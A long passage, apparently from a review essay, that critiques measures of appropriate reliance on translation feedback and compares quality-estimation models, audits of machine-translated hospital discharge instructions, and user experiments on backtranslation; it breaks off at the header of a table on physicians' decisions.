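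The flaw affects what one can conclude from published results. Averaged over the four kinds of feedback that Ki and colleagues tested, accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points and CWA by 15.3 points. They took the larger rise in CWA to mean that feedback improved accurate, well-calibrated decisions more than accuracy alone, but CWA's scale is twice as long as accuracy's. If every participant had claimed full confidence before and after the feedback, the same decisions would have raised CWA by 16.6 points without any calibration. Average CWA after feedback would also have been higher, at 0.41 instead of 0.37.

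The participants had no reason to exaggerate their confidence, because their bonus depended on accuracy. But feedback that only makes people more confident will still raise the CWA of anyone who is right more than half the time. This is a risk with backtranslation, which in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment made senders more confident without improving the translations. Reporting accuracy and a Brier score separately would show whether decisions improved or only confidence did.

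### When appropriate reliance is just accuracy

Ki and colleagues also sort decisions by whether they were right before and after the feedback. Over-reliance is a change from right to wrong, and under-reliance is a wrong decision that stays wrong. Appropriate reliance is a right decision that stays right or a wrong one that becomes right. That includes every correct final decision and no wrong ones, so the rate of appropriate reliance under this definition equals the final accuracy.

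Their figures support this. Adding up the counts for appropriate reliance gives 64.4% for participants who saw highlighted errors, 68.6% for those who read an explanation by a language model, 71.7% for backtranslation and 76.9% for a table of questions and answers about the text. The accuracies they report for the same groups are nearly identical, at 64.7%, 69.3%, 71.6% and 76.5%, so an improvement in both measures is a single finding.

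Breaking down the errors adds information, but percentages of all decisions are hard to compare between groups, because a group that starts with more right decisions has more of them to abandon and fewer wrong ones to correct. Dividing each count by the number of first decisions that could have changed in that way removes this effect. In the group that read explanations, participants abandoned 48 of 226 right first decisions, or 21%, and corrected 69 of 134 wrong ones, or 51%. As shares of all 360 decisions, these changes are only 13% and 19%, which makes the explanations look both less harmful and less helpful than they were.

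### Relying on the feedback or on the translation

On sentence 4, the sender followed a false warning and withheld a good translation. Most of the formulas count this as over-reliance, but the sender relied too much on the warning, not on the translation.

The difference is large in practice. In Ki and colleagues' counts, the four groups together made 138 decisions classed as over-reliance. In 77 of these, a participant who had meant to share a good translation withheld it after seeing the feedback. In the other 61, the participant shared a bad translation. The under-reliance count is even more misleading for readers interested in the translation, because in 202 of its 288 decisions the participant went on sharing a bad one. Judged by what would have reached the Spanish-speaking neighbour in the study's scenario, those 202 decisions, about 70% of the total, would count as over-reliance.

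Backtranslation creates a further difficulty because it contains no recommendation. RAIR and RSR require advice that is right or wrong, and the backtranslated English is neither until the sender interprets it. When someone still shares a bad translation after reading its backtranslation, the backtranslation may have hidden the error, as it did with "tit for tat", or the sender may have overlooked a visible one. Ki and colleagues' formula counts both cases as under-reliance. It would even count sentence 10 as under-reliance, although the sender followed the label's recommendation.

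Scoring what happens to the text is simpler for questions about translation. Over-reliance is the share of bad translations that the sender passes on, and under-reliance is the share of good ones that the sender withholds. The sender in the example passed on two of four bad translations and withheld one of six good ones. These rates don't require a first decision or any assumption about what the feedback recommended, so they also work for backtranslation and for senders who get no feedback.

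### Telling good from bad, or just saying no

A sender who withholds nearly every translation will withhold most of the bad ones, even without being able to tell them from the good ones. Accuracy reflects both this general tendency to withhold and the ability to tell good translations from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how people detect faint signals, measures the two separately.

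The theory assumes that each translation gives the sender some impression of its quality. Good translations make a better impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The sender shares a translation if the impression is above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad translations, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. With the formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), both follow from two rates:

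d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of good translations that the sender passes on, and F is the share of bad translations that the sender passes on. z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the sender cannot tell good translations from bad. The sender leans towards withholding if c is positive and towards sharing if c is negative. In the ten-sentence example, F falls from 3/4 to 2/4 after the labels while H stays at 5/6, so d′ rises from 0.29 to 0.97.

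The next table applies the formulas to Ki and colleagues' counts. The first row pools all participants before they saw any feedback.

| Feedback | Good translations shared | Bad translations shared | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 49% | 62% | 0.65 | −0.30 |
| Highlighted errors | 75% | 46% | 64% | 0.76 | −0.28 |
| Language-model explanation | 69% | 32% | 69% | 0.97 | −0.01 |
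| Backtranslation | 81% | 38% | 72% | 1.19 | −0.29 |
| Questions and answers | 85% | 31% | 77% | 1.53 | −0.27 |

Sensitivity was higher with every kind of feedback than without, but only the explanations removed the participants' bias towards sharing. Accuracy doesn't show this difference. The group with backtranslation was slightly more accurate than the group with explanations, but the explanation group shared fewer bad translations (57 out of 180, against 68) and withheld more good ones (56, against 34). If sharing a bad translation is more than twice as bad as withholding a good one, the explanation group made better decisions overall, despite its lower accuracy. With groups of this size, a gap of 11 bad translations could be chance, so the example shows only that the ranking can depend on how serious each kind of error is.

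The right value of c varies between senders. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines the best criterion as the one that maximises the expected payoff. That criterion depends on the stakes, as the doctor's threshold for handing over a sheet does, and on how common bad translations are. Half of the translations in Ki and colleagues' study were bad. If only one in 20 had been bad, the participants without feedback would have scored 72% instead of 62% with the same habits, and someone who shared every translation would have scored 95%.

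*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same analysis to AI advice in general, counting right advice that is followed as a hit and wrong advice that is followed as a false alarm. When the decision has two options and the person disagrees with the AI, the hit rate is RAIR and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR. Across ten sets of published data, people who disagreed with right advice adopted it in 34% of cases, and those who disagreed with wrong advice rejected it in 80%. People who seldom change their minds will reject most wrong advice whether or not they can tell it is wrong, so the 80% is not by itself evidence of good judgement. The two averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means weak discrimination and a strong tendency to keep one's first answer. Berger and colleagues conclude that people both discriminate too poorly and take too little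 advice.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment is a more extreme case. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Without explanations, participants had an RSR of 72% and a RAIR of 30%, meaning they switched to wrong advice 28% of the time and to right advice 30% of the time. They could hardly tell right advice from wrong (d′ = 0.04) and were simply reluctant to switch, although the researchers read the RSR as an ability to recognise wrong advice.

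Other participants also saw which words had influenced the AI's prediction. Their rate of switching rose to 39% for right advice and 31% for wrong advice, so d′ was 0.23. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI, because the drop in RSR was not statistically significant. That is weak support, since the claim depends on whether switching rose reliably more for right advice than for wrong advice. Each of the four rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference of about 7 points between the two rises could well be chance.

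The experiment also shows how the mix of cases can decide whether reliance counts as appropriate. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of the ones participants saw. Participants with explanations were 56% accurate, compared with 54% on their own and 50% for the AI, so they met the standard of doing better together than either did alone. If they had seen an ordinary mix of reviews, switched answers at the same rates, and made mistakes independently of the AI's, they would have been about 67% accurate. They would then have failed the standard, because the AI alone would have been far more accurate.

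Later experiments also show why both rates need to be checked. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR, as would be expected if people became more willing to follow the AI in general. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised its measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper cautions that the gain is not evidence that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

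Signal detection also has limits. Its formulas assume that impressions of good and bad translations follow normal curves with the same spread. Averaging over people with different thresholds, as in the table above, tends to make d′ look smaller than it is for a typical person. Calculating d′ for each person is also awkward, because someone who shares all ten good translations has an H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. Researchers usually adjust the counts slightly to avoid this, but with ten sentences of each kind, one changed answer can still change a person's d′ a good deal.

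### Where the gold labels come from

All these scores except the agreement and switch rates require someone to know the right answer. Mehandru and colleagues had three bilingual physicians judge whether each Chinese sentence was adequate and how much clinical risk it carried. The physicians worked independently, then resolved their disagreements about risk by discussion. They found 13 of the 28 sentences inadequate, including at least four they rated no more than mildly risky. Because the study scored decisions by adequacy alone, a physician who withheld exactly the nine sentences with moderate or worse risk would have scored at most 24 out of 28, or 86%.

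Ki and colleagues asked five bilingual annotators whether each of 40 Spanish translations was safe to share or needed review. They measured the agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the proportion of pairs of annotators who agree, averaged over the translations, and Pₑ is the proportion expected if they had chosen at random with the same overall preferences. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The paper reports a kappa of 0.449, which it calls moderate. If the annotators chose each answer about equally often, Pₑ is about 0.5 and P is about 0.72, so two annotators would have disagreed on more than a quarter of the translations.

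Some of that disagreement may come from missed errors, but "safe to share" is also a judgement about stakes, and two people who see the same small error can reasonably differ about whether it matters. In signal detection terms, they may have the same sensitivity but different criteria. A majority vote then reflects the most common criterion, which may not be the right one for the person receiving the translation.

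For the experiment, Ki and colleagues kept 20 translations with high annotator agreement. All five annotators agreed on the ten good ones, and on average four of the five agreed on the ten bad ones. An annotator picked at random would therefore match the gold labels 90% of the time, which is a fairer ceiling than 100% for participants who know little Spanish. This figure is slightly too high because each annotator's own vote helped set the labels.

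Keeping only the clearer cases makes the scores more trustworthy because fewer of the gold labels are likely to be wrong. If one label in ten is wrong, independently of the participants' own mistakes, people who are right 80% of the time will appear to be right only 74% of the time. But the selection also removes translations that bilingual people disagree about, and senders may need the most help with those. Researchers could keep them and give partial credit. If three of five annotators would share a translation, sharing it could earn 0.6 of a point and withholding it 0.4, so a sender would lose little by siding with the minority on a close call.

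## Tests of translations without users

To apply the threshold rule, the doctor needs an estimate of how often a translation contains a harmful error. Researchers can produce one without involving a doctor or patient by having software score the output, asking bilingual raters to look for mistakes, or checking whether questions about the original can still be answered from the translation.

### How a QE model learns from human ratings

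A QE model imitates the ratings of people who can read both languages, so its developers must first collect such ratings. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes the usual methods. In Direct Assessment, a rater gives each translation a score from 0 to 100. With Multidimensional Quality Metrics, the rater marks every faulty stretch of text and records the type of error and whether it is minor or major. Error Span Annotation (ESA) omits the error types but adds a score from 0 to 100 at the end. These methods are slow, and ten bilingual speakers who tried ESA for the paper took about two minutes per text. Zouhar and Kocmi also reviewed 82 papers on translation models from 2025 and found that 55 reported no human evaluation.

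A typical QE model starts as a multilingual language model. It takes an original and a translation and outputs a score x. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the average squared difference, (x − y)², between its scores and human ratings y. COMET-QE, the model used for the labels in Mehandru and colleagues' experiment, was trained this way. So was Google's model in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), which was trained on ratings collected for the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where research groups enter their systems in an annual contest. Many newer QE systems skip this training. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) prompted a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, to score each passage and didn't ask for a list of errors or a justification.

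To test a QE model, developers compare its scores with human ratings it has not seen, usually by calculating Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the model's score for translation i, yᵢ is the human rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise in a straight line with the ratings, and 0 if there is no linear relation. A model that scored every translation 20 points too high would have the same r as one that scored them all correctly, because the average would also rise by 20 and xᵢ − x̄ would stay the same. This doesn't matter for ranking translation systems, but it matters to the doctor, who has a single sentence and needs to know what score is good enough.

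### Turning a score into a label

Mehandru and colleagues needed cutoffs to turn COMET-QE's scores into labels for their physicians. They asked a bilingual physician to judge 125 translated sentences from simulated conversations between patients and doctors. In signal detection terms, H is the share of good translations that score above a given cutoff, and F is the share of bad ones that do. Plotting H against F for every possible cutoff gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The researchers used such curves to choose two cutoffs on a scale from −1 to 1. A translation that scored above 0.101 got the label "consistent", and one below 0.072 got the lowest label. A change of 0.03 in the score could therefore move a sentence from the best label to the worst.

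Mehandru and colleagues report that, on the 28 sentences in the experiment, COMET-QE was 66% accurate at detecting adequate translations and 73% accurate at detecting those with no clinically significant error. These percentages match the share of good translations that got the best label, "consistent", which was 10 of the 15 adequate translations and 8 of the 11 with no clinically significant error. They leave out the bad translations. COMET-QE also rated 4 of the 13 inadequate translations "consistent", including two of the nine that carried a moderate or worse clinical risk. Across all 28 sentences, treating "consistent" as adequate and any other label as inadequate would have been right for 19 (68%), while calling every translation adequate would have been right for 15 (54%).

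The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of good translations that the model passes, and FN is the number it holds back. TN is the number of bad translations it holds back, and FP is the number it passes. For the physicians' sentences, TP is 10, FN is 5, TN is 9 and FP is 4. This gives an MCC of 0.36, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

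WMT (2026) uses the MCC to score a new task in which QE systems pick out error-free passages, which people can use "without further human intervention". This test is much closer to the doctor's decision than a correlation is. But the MCC doesn't reflect the stakes, since a missed error lowers it by the same amount on a pill bottle as on a museum leaflet.

Whether a passage counts as "error-free" also depends on a cutoff in the human ratings. When Garland and Berger prepared for the task, they counted a passage as error-free if it had an ESA score of at least 85 and no marked errors. But WMT changed its rating method in 2026 to show raters several translations side by side, and they could not know whether the best cutoff for the 2025 data would still be the best. They therefore looked for prompts whose MCC stayed fairly steady across a range of cutoffs, even if its peak was slightly lower.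 A hospital that installs a QE tool likewise can't be sure that a cutoff chosen on other data will suit its own texts. Mehandru and colleagues, for example, used cutoffs that came from conversations in an experiment on written instructions.

Garland and Berger had more trouble with Northern Sámi. Neither speaks the language, and they had no rated translations in it, so they took 2,000 passages and damaged half of them at random by dropping words, adding stray ones or changing the punctuation. They admit that this is far from a real test set. Developers will probably have the most trouble checking a QE model in the same languages for which a sender would have the most trouble finding a bilingual colleague.

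### Translation and QE in 2026

In the 2025 round of WMT, human raters judged systems in 15 language pairs. According to a summary by Localazy, a company that sells translation software, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best in 14 pairs and at least equalled the human translation in ten of them. Human translations reached the top group in only six pairs.

Such rankings depend on which kind of human translation the software is compared with. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank the next year's entries. Machine translations corrected by people came first or second in every language pair that included them, with an average rank of 1.3, while human translations made from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may have been more polished. The paper also suggests that a model judging without a reference translation may give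 higher ranks to translations that stay close to the structure of the original. Only human ratings could show which explanation is right.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), by a team at the Chinese company Tencent, compares current systems on 20 language pairs from WMT's 2026 contest. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored about 89, and Microsoft Translator scored 67. On an easier test set, FLORES-200, Microsoft's score for translation to and from English was 89 for 33 languages and 79 for 64 others with fewer resources, while Claude's was 95 for both groups. Translation software has usually done well in Spanish and badly in small languages. That gap may be narrowing for the best language models, though an average over 64 languages can hide poor scores in some of them.

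Those scores come from two language models acting as judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. The highest score on the WMT texts, 93, went to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the next highest to a newer Qwen model. A third judge, from OpenAI, also put these two systems at the top, but by a smaller margin, so the first two judges' apparent bias towards their own model families can't fully explain the result.

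Capable systems still omit or add content. The Tencent team analysed 5,000 real-world samples and found such errors in 21% of their previous model's output. Their new model reduced that figure by 74%, to between 5% and 6%.

QE has improved too. The table shows some of the results that *Hy-MT3* reports for WMT's 2026 task of predicting human scores, averaged over eight language pairs. The segment-level figure measures how well differences between the QE scores of competing translations correlate with differences between their human ratings. The system-level figure measures agreement with human ratings about which of two translation systems is better.

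| Evaluator | Needs a reference translation | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric, Tencent's own evaluator | no | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET22 | yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF, which counts shared character sequences | yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| COMETKiwi22 | no | 0.426 | 0.724 |

COMETKiwi22 is a year newer than the QE model the physicians used and belongs to the same family. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. That share is about 18% for COMETKiwi22 and about 55% for the best evaluators. A doctor today could have a much better label than the physicians had in 2023. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that small open models also outperform older QE models at ranking systems, so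 a hospital could run the check without sending patients' data to an outside company. But every evaluator in the table is better at comparing systems than at comparing individual translations, and the doctor needs a judgement on an individual translation.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the human ratings. The Tencent team had ten annotators who had majored in English score 651 translations between English and Chinese. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points out of 100. When the team paired translations of the same text, the annotators agreed with the experts' gold standard about which was better only 54.7% of the time on average. TransRubric agreed with it 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators. The team also calls its evaluator far more consistent, because ten runs on the same translation varied by only 3.3 points. An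 evaluator can be consistent by repeating the same mistake, however, and the comparison is unfair to the annotators, since ten runs of one evaluator are more like one person answering ten times than like ten people.

### Audits of hospital discharge instructions

In an audit, experts check a sample of real translations for errors. In Khoong and colleagues' 2019 audit, Google Translate accurately translated 92% of sentences from emergency department instructions into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Errors in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused clinically significant harm. People still cite these figures in discussions of medical translation, although the software tested is now seven years old.

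Martos and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using professional translations as the standard. They took 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued between May 2023 and May 2024, 27 of which were entirely templated text. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated them into Spanish, Vietnamese, Chinese and Somali. The hospital had also considered using a language model, but its language staff preferred Azure's output in a small trial, and its informatics leaders feared that a language model would invent content.

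The researchers cut the instructions into 148 passages of roughly 30 to 80 words. For each language, two other professional translators scored the translations for fluency, adequacy, meaning and the severity of errors. These raters trained together on six instructions and divided the passages between them. The same rater scored both versions of each passage without being told which was the machine's. The raters may sometimes have guessed, because the machine's Chinese averaged 3.0 out of 5 for fluency and the professionals' averaged 3.9.

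In Spanish, the machine translations were no worse than the professional ones in adequacy and severity, where "no worse" meant a gap of less than 0.2 points. They narrowly missed that standard in meaning and were clearly worse in fluency. In the other three languages, they were worse on every scale. The table shows the share of passages, and of whole instructions, that contained at least one clinically impactful error.

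| Language | Passages, machine | Passages, professional | Instructions, machine | Instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82.4% | 38.2% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97.1% | 32.4% |

The rates for whole instructions are higher because a longer text has more places for an error. If each passage has a chance e of containing one, and errors fall independently, the chance that a sheet of n passages contains at least one is:

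1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The sheets averaged about 4.4 passages each (148/34). With e at 7%, the formula gives 27%, close to the 23.5% that Martos and colleagues found for the machine's Spanish translations. Khoong and colleagues found potentially harmful errors in 2% of Spanish sentences and 8% of Chinese sentences. At those rates, the formula gives at least one such error in about 18% of ten-sentence Spanish sheets and 57% of Chinese ones. Errors may cluster in the same sheets, which would make these figures too high.

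A doctor hands over a whole sheet, so the threshold rule should use the error rate for whole sheets. In Spanish, the machine version had an impactful error in eight of the 34 sheets and the professional version in four, so the difference between p and q is 0.12. Counting passages instead would give a difference of zero, because each version had ten passages with such an error, and would suggest that there is nothing to gain by waiting for a professional. With only 34 sheets, the 0.12 difference could well be chance. If it is real, a Spanish-speaking family should wait for the professional version when waiting would do less than about an eighth as much harm as the error.

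Comparisons between languages need more care than comparisons within one, because each language had its own pair of raters. The Chinese pair may have been strict. They found impactful errors in more than half of the professionally translated sheets, which seems too high for a hospital's professional translators. Strict raters would raise the machine's error rate as well, so the gap between machine and professional translations is better evidence than either rate alone. That gap was still by far the largest for Somali.

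Two studies from 2026 tested systems from 2024 for use in emergency departments. Wu and colleagues had a physician write four sets of instructions, adapted from real ones, and translated them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese with ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. One professional medical translator per language scored the translations without knowing which tool had produced them. Overall scores were similar, at 3.79 out of 5 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate. Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful content in three of their 12 translations, two in Albanian and one in Portuguese, and ChatGPT-4 produced none.

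With so few sheets, a gap of three could easily be due to chance. A tool that made a harmful error in one sheet in five would still have about a 7% chance of translating 12 sheets without one. The sheets were also short, at 65 to 109 words, while the median in Martos and colleagues' study was 243, so the shares of faulty sheets in the two studies are not comparable. Some of the harm was also not really caused by the software. The translators objected to abbreviations that the tools had left unexplained, but an English-speaking patient might not have understood them in the original either.

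Carreras Tartak and colleagues used a larger sample but only one language. They gave 100 randomly chosen sheets to Claude Sonnet 3.5, with a prompt they had refined on other sheets from the same department. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified interpreters scored the translations out of 5, where 3 or less meant unfit for clinical use. Only one translation got a 3, from one reviewer, who objected to *conmoción cerebral* as a translation of "concussion". On review, the team accepted the term as one of several correct translations.

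That leaves no unacceptable sheets out of 100, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The rate in Martos and colleagues' Spanish sample was 23.5%, but the system, sheets, scoring guide and raters all differed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the language model. Carreras Tartak and colleagues also had no professional translations in the set. Their result gives the doctor a good estimate of p for that hospital and model, but no estimate of q.

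Other evidence from about the same time is less uniform. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation by Kong and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both translated more than 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, ChatGPT-4 reached about 89% and Google Translate about 80%, and up to 6% of the instructions contained a potentially harmful error. Russian has many speakers and plenty of text online, so translation can be less accurate even for a widely used language. A hospital would have to repeat the evaluation for each language it serves and whenever the software changes.

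### Asking questions of the translation

Another approach is to ask questions about the original and see whether someone can answer them from the translation alone. Unlike an error count, this tests whether the text still serves its purpose. In *Evaluation of MT Systems by TOEFL* (1993), Tomita and colleagues machine-translated passages from TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, into Japanese and had Japanese readers answer the comprehension questions.

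Jones and colleagues (2005) ran a similar study using an Arabic test that the US government uses for its own staff. English speakers read the passages in machine translation or professional translation and answered questions in English. With machine translation they could perform at level 2 of the government's scale, which roughly means following straightforward factual text, but not at level 3, which requires inferring what the text leaves unstated. The systems are long obsolete, but the method produces results that people who have to use a translation can interpret, unlike a correlation of 0.74.

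Comparing scores with those from the professional translation is important because some questions are hard to answer from any text. It also helps to know how people score with no text at all. If patients can guess 60% of the answers about a wrist fracture from common sense, a score of 70% with the machine translation means it helped only a little.

Language models can now write the questions and answer them. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) built AskQE for a sender who can't read the translation. The model extracts individual facts from the English original and writes questions about them. The software translates the output back into English, and the model answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. If the two answers differ, the translation may contain an error.

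In Martos and colleagues' study, one translation of an instruction to check that the nasogastric tube is in the right place before each feeding turned the tube into a "test tube". The answer to "What should you check before each feeding?" is "the nasogastric tube" in the original and should be "the test tube" in the back-translation. For the asthma plan whose translation left out the line about rescue medication, the question "What do I need to take in the yellow zone?" would have no answer in the back-translation.

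Comparing the answers is a problem in itself. A common method is word overlap, measured by the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the second answer that also occur in the first, and recall is the share of words in the first that also occur in the second. If "the" is left out, the two tube answers share one word of two, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, even though the error is dangerous. "Go to hospital" and "visit the emergency department" share no words and would score zero, although a patient would do the same thing in response to either. Measures that compare meanings handle the second case better, but they may also rate two kinds of tube as nearly the same.

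AskQE matched human ratings of biomedical translations better than the other QE methods its developers tried. It still depends on a back-translation, which can hide a real error or introduce a new one. It also shows where the meaning may have changed, as did the question-and-answer tables in Ki and colleagues' experiment with users.

Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, applied the idea to whole paragraphs, where sentence-by-sentence scores can miss broken connections between sentences. Their system generates comprehension questions about the original or a reference translation, then checks how well a language model can answer them from each translation being compared. On literary texts, it ranked translations about as well as the leading metrics, and sometimes better, without being trained to match human ratings.

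However, a language model trained on many discharge instructions may work out that "test tube" should be "feeding tube" when a worried parent might not. The questions also direct the model to particular facts. Nobody asks a patient at home what to take in the yellow zone, and if the sheet lacks that line, the patient has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

### Which errors would anyone notice?

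An audit that counts harmful errors can favour the system that misleads more patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one system makes a harmful error in ten of every 100 sheets and another in six. The audit would favour the second system. If eight of the first system's ten errors are as odd as "changes in poetry", patients notice them and call the hospital, so two patients per 100 are left with a wrong instruction they believe. If all six of the second system's errors are omissions that leave the text reading smoothly, six patients are. As software becomes more fluent, a larger share of the remaining errors may read smoothly.

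Audits can't correct for this, because their raters work under conditions that no user shares. In Martos and colleagues' study, the raters knew both languages, read the English and the translation side by side, and were told to look for mistakes. Neither the doctor nor the patient can make that comparison. A patient who notices something odd may phone, ask a bilingual relative, guess, or skip the drug, and the harm depends on which they do.

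## Experiments on the decision to send a translation

Audits estimate how often translations are wrong, but a hospital also needs to know whether doctors would withhold the wrong ones. Three experiments gave senders a similar task and tested whether feedback on translation quality helped. Their results for backtranslation look contradictory. In the 2021 experiment, backtranslation made senders more confident without improving their messages. In 2023, physicians who saw it withheld more of the dangerous translations, but their overall score barely changed. In 2025, it improved the accuracy of senders' decisions more than three other kinds of feedback did. The experiments differed in almost every other respect.

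| | Zouhar and colleagues | Mehandru and colleagues | Ki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Senders | 52 English speakers | 65 physicians | 72 English speakers |
| Translation into | Czech or Estonian | Chinese | Spanish |
| Task | write a message | hand over or withhold 28 sentences | share 20 sentences or send them for review |
| Source of errors | the software | the software | the researchers |
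| Feedback | backtranslation, highlighted English words, paraphrases | QE label or backtranslation | highlighted Spanish words, explanation, backtranslation, or questions and answers |
| Main measure | quality of the final message | CWA | accuracy and CWA |

### Rewriting a message until it looks right

Zouhar and colleagues showed participants a screenshot of a web form, such as a hotel booking page with a special request filled in. Participants put the request into English in their own words while the software translated it, and could keep rewording it until they were satisfied. They then rated their confidence in the translation from 1 to 5. For each form, the tool switched three kinds of feedback on or off at random. It could show a backtranslation, highlight in red the English words that seemed to have caused errors, and list paraphrases produced by translating the English into 41 other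 languages and back. Participants completed 2,486 forms, and 15 native speakers of Czech or Estonian rated the final translations.

Backtranslation raised confidence by 0.6 points, but no combination of feedback significantly changed overall quality. The published averages for "no feedback" and for paraphrases alone are identical, which looks like a copying error, so it is safer to compare the other combinations. Quality averaged 4.23 out of 5 across the four combinations that included backtranslation and 4.14 across the three that offered only other kinds of feedback.

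The participants' earlier drafts help to explain why quality rose so little. Nearly 69% of cases had no earlier complete version to compare, so for most messages the feedback could reassure the sender but had no visible effect on the wording. In the remaining cases, senders whose only feedback was backtranslation found English that the software translated better, and the match between the translation and their own English rose by 0.33 points from draft to final version. But the new English was 0.24 points further from the request on the form, so the translation's match with that request rose by only 0.10, which was not significant. Zouhar and colleagues suspect that their raters sometimes counted a harmless rewording as a change of meaning, in which case the true gain was larger.

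Rewording the source text could improve or worsen the translation. The software translated "English" in "I teach my son English" as "Englishman", and a sender fixed this by writing "English language". Another sender wrote that an ID was "out of date" instead of that it "has expired", which changed a correct Czech translation into one meaning roughly that the ID had become obsolete.

*Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* reports that feedback made senders more confident without improving the translations. The extra confidence may have been justified. The translations were mostly good, with an average rating of 4.19, while confidence averaged 3.59, so some senders may have begun with too little. Appropriate reliance depends on whether confidence rises more for good translations than for bad ones. Across all conditions combined, the correlation between confidence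 and quality was only 0.14.

Senders' confidence also depended on things that had little to do with translation quality. One of the Czech systems was a smaller, faster model trained to imitate a better one. Senders were as confident in its output as in the better system's (3.73 against 3.70), although the raters scored it lower (4.19 against 4.33). Confidence was lowest, at 2.84, when senders saw only highlighting, although quality was about the same as with paraphrases alone. The model that chose the highlights was poor, with an MCC between 0.12 and 0.28, so the red words worried senders but gave them little useful information.

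This experiment tested rewriting the original and trying again, which is another option for senders besides sending or not sending the translation. Senders who could see the backtranslation did this slightly better at most. No participant had to choose whether to send a translation.

### What the physicians did with a backtranslation

Mehandru and colleagues tested how physicians decide whether to send a translation. The physicians knew no Chinese but often saw patients who spoke little English, and 45% did so every day. Almost a third used Google Translate for discharge instructions at least once a month. Each physician first judged all 28 sentences without feedback. Then 30 of them judged the same sentences again with a quality estimation (QE) label, and 35 with a backtranslation from the same Google system that produced the Chinese.

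In the first round, the physicians were instructed to ignore lawsuits and regulations and to assume that an interpreter had already explained the text. The printed instructions for the second round repeat the legal point but leave out the interpreter, and they add a question about how much of each sentence the patient would understand. The physicians may therefore have pictured the patient a little differently the second time, regardless of the feedback they got.

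Average CWA rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the QE label and from 7.9 to 8.6 with backtranslation. These figures are presumably percentages, so 19.6 would mean 0.196 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the QE group, some of the physicians' decisions, or their sense of which ones were right, probably improved. CWA also rewards confidence, but if these physicians had kept the same decisions and raised their confidence from an average of 3 to the maximum of 5 throughout, their score would have reached only 18.7.

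Mehandru and colleagues report 58 degrees of freedom for the QE group's improvement, which is the number for 60 separate people. The test should have paired each of the 30 physicians' two scores, which would give 29. The 68 degrees of freedom for the backtranslation group fit the same mistake. People who score well once tend to score well again, and a test that ignores this usually makes a real change harder to detect. The evidence for the QE group's gain is therefore probably stronger than its p-value of 0.03 indicates.

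The comparison between the two groups is less certain. The QE group finished 11 points ahead, but it had started 3.3 points ahead, so its gain was 7.7 points larger. Based on the published standard deviations, this difference would be statistically significant if physicians' first and second scores correlated at roughly 0.3 or more. A correlation that high is plausible, but only the raw data could confirm it.

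The backtranslation group did far better on dangerous sentences. The next table gives the share of physicians who decided correctly on the seven sentences that Mehandru and colleagues list separately.

| Content of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Correct with backtranslation | Correct with QE label |
|---|---|---|---|
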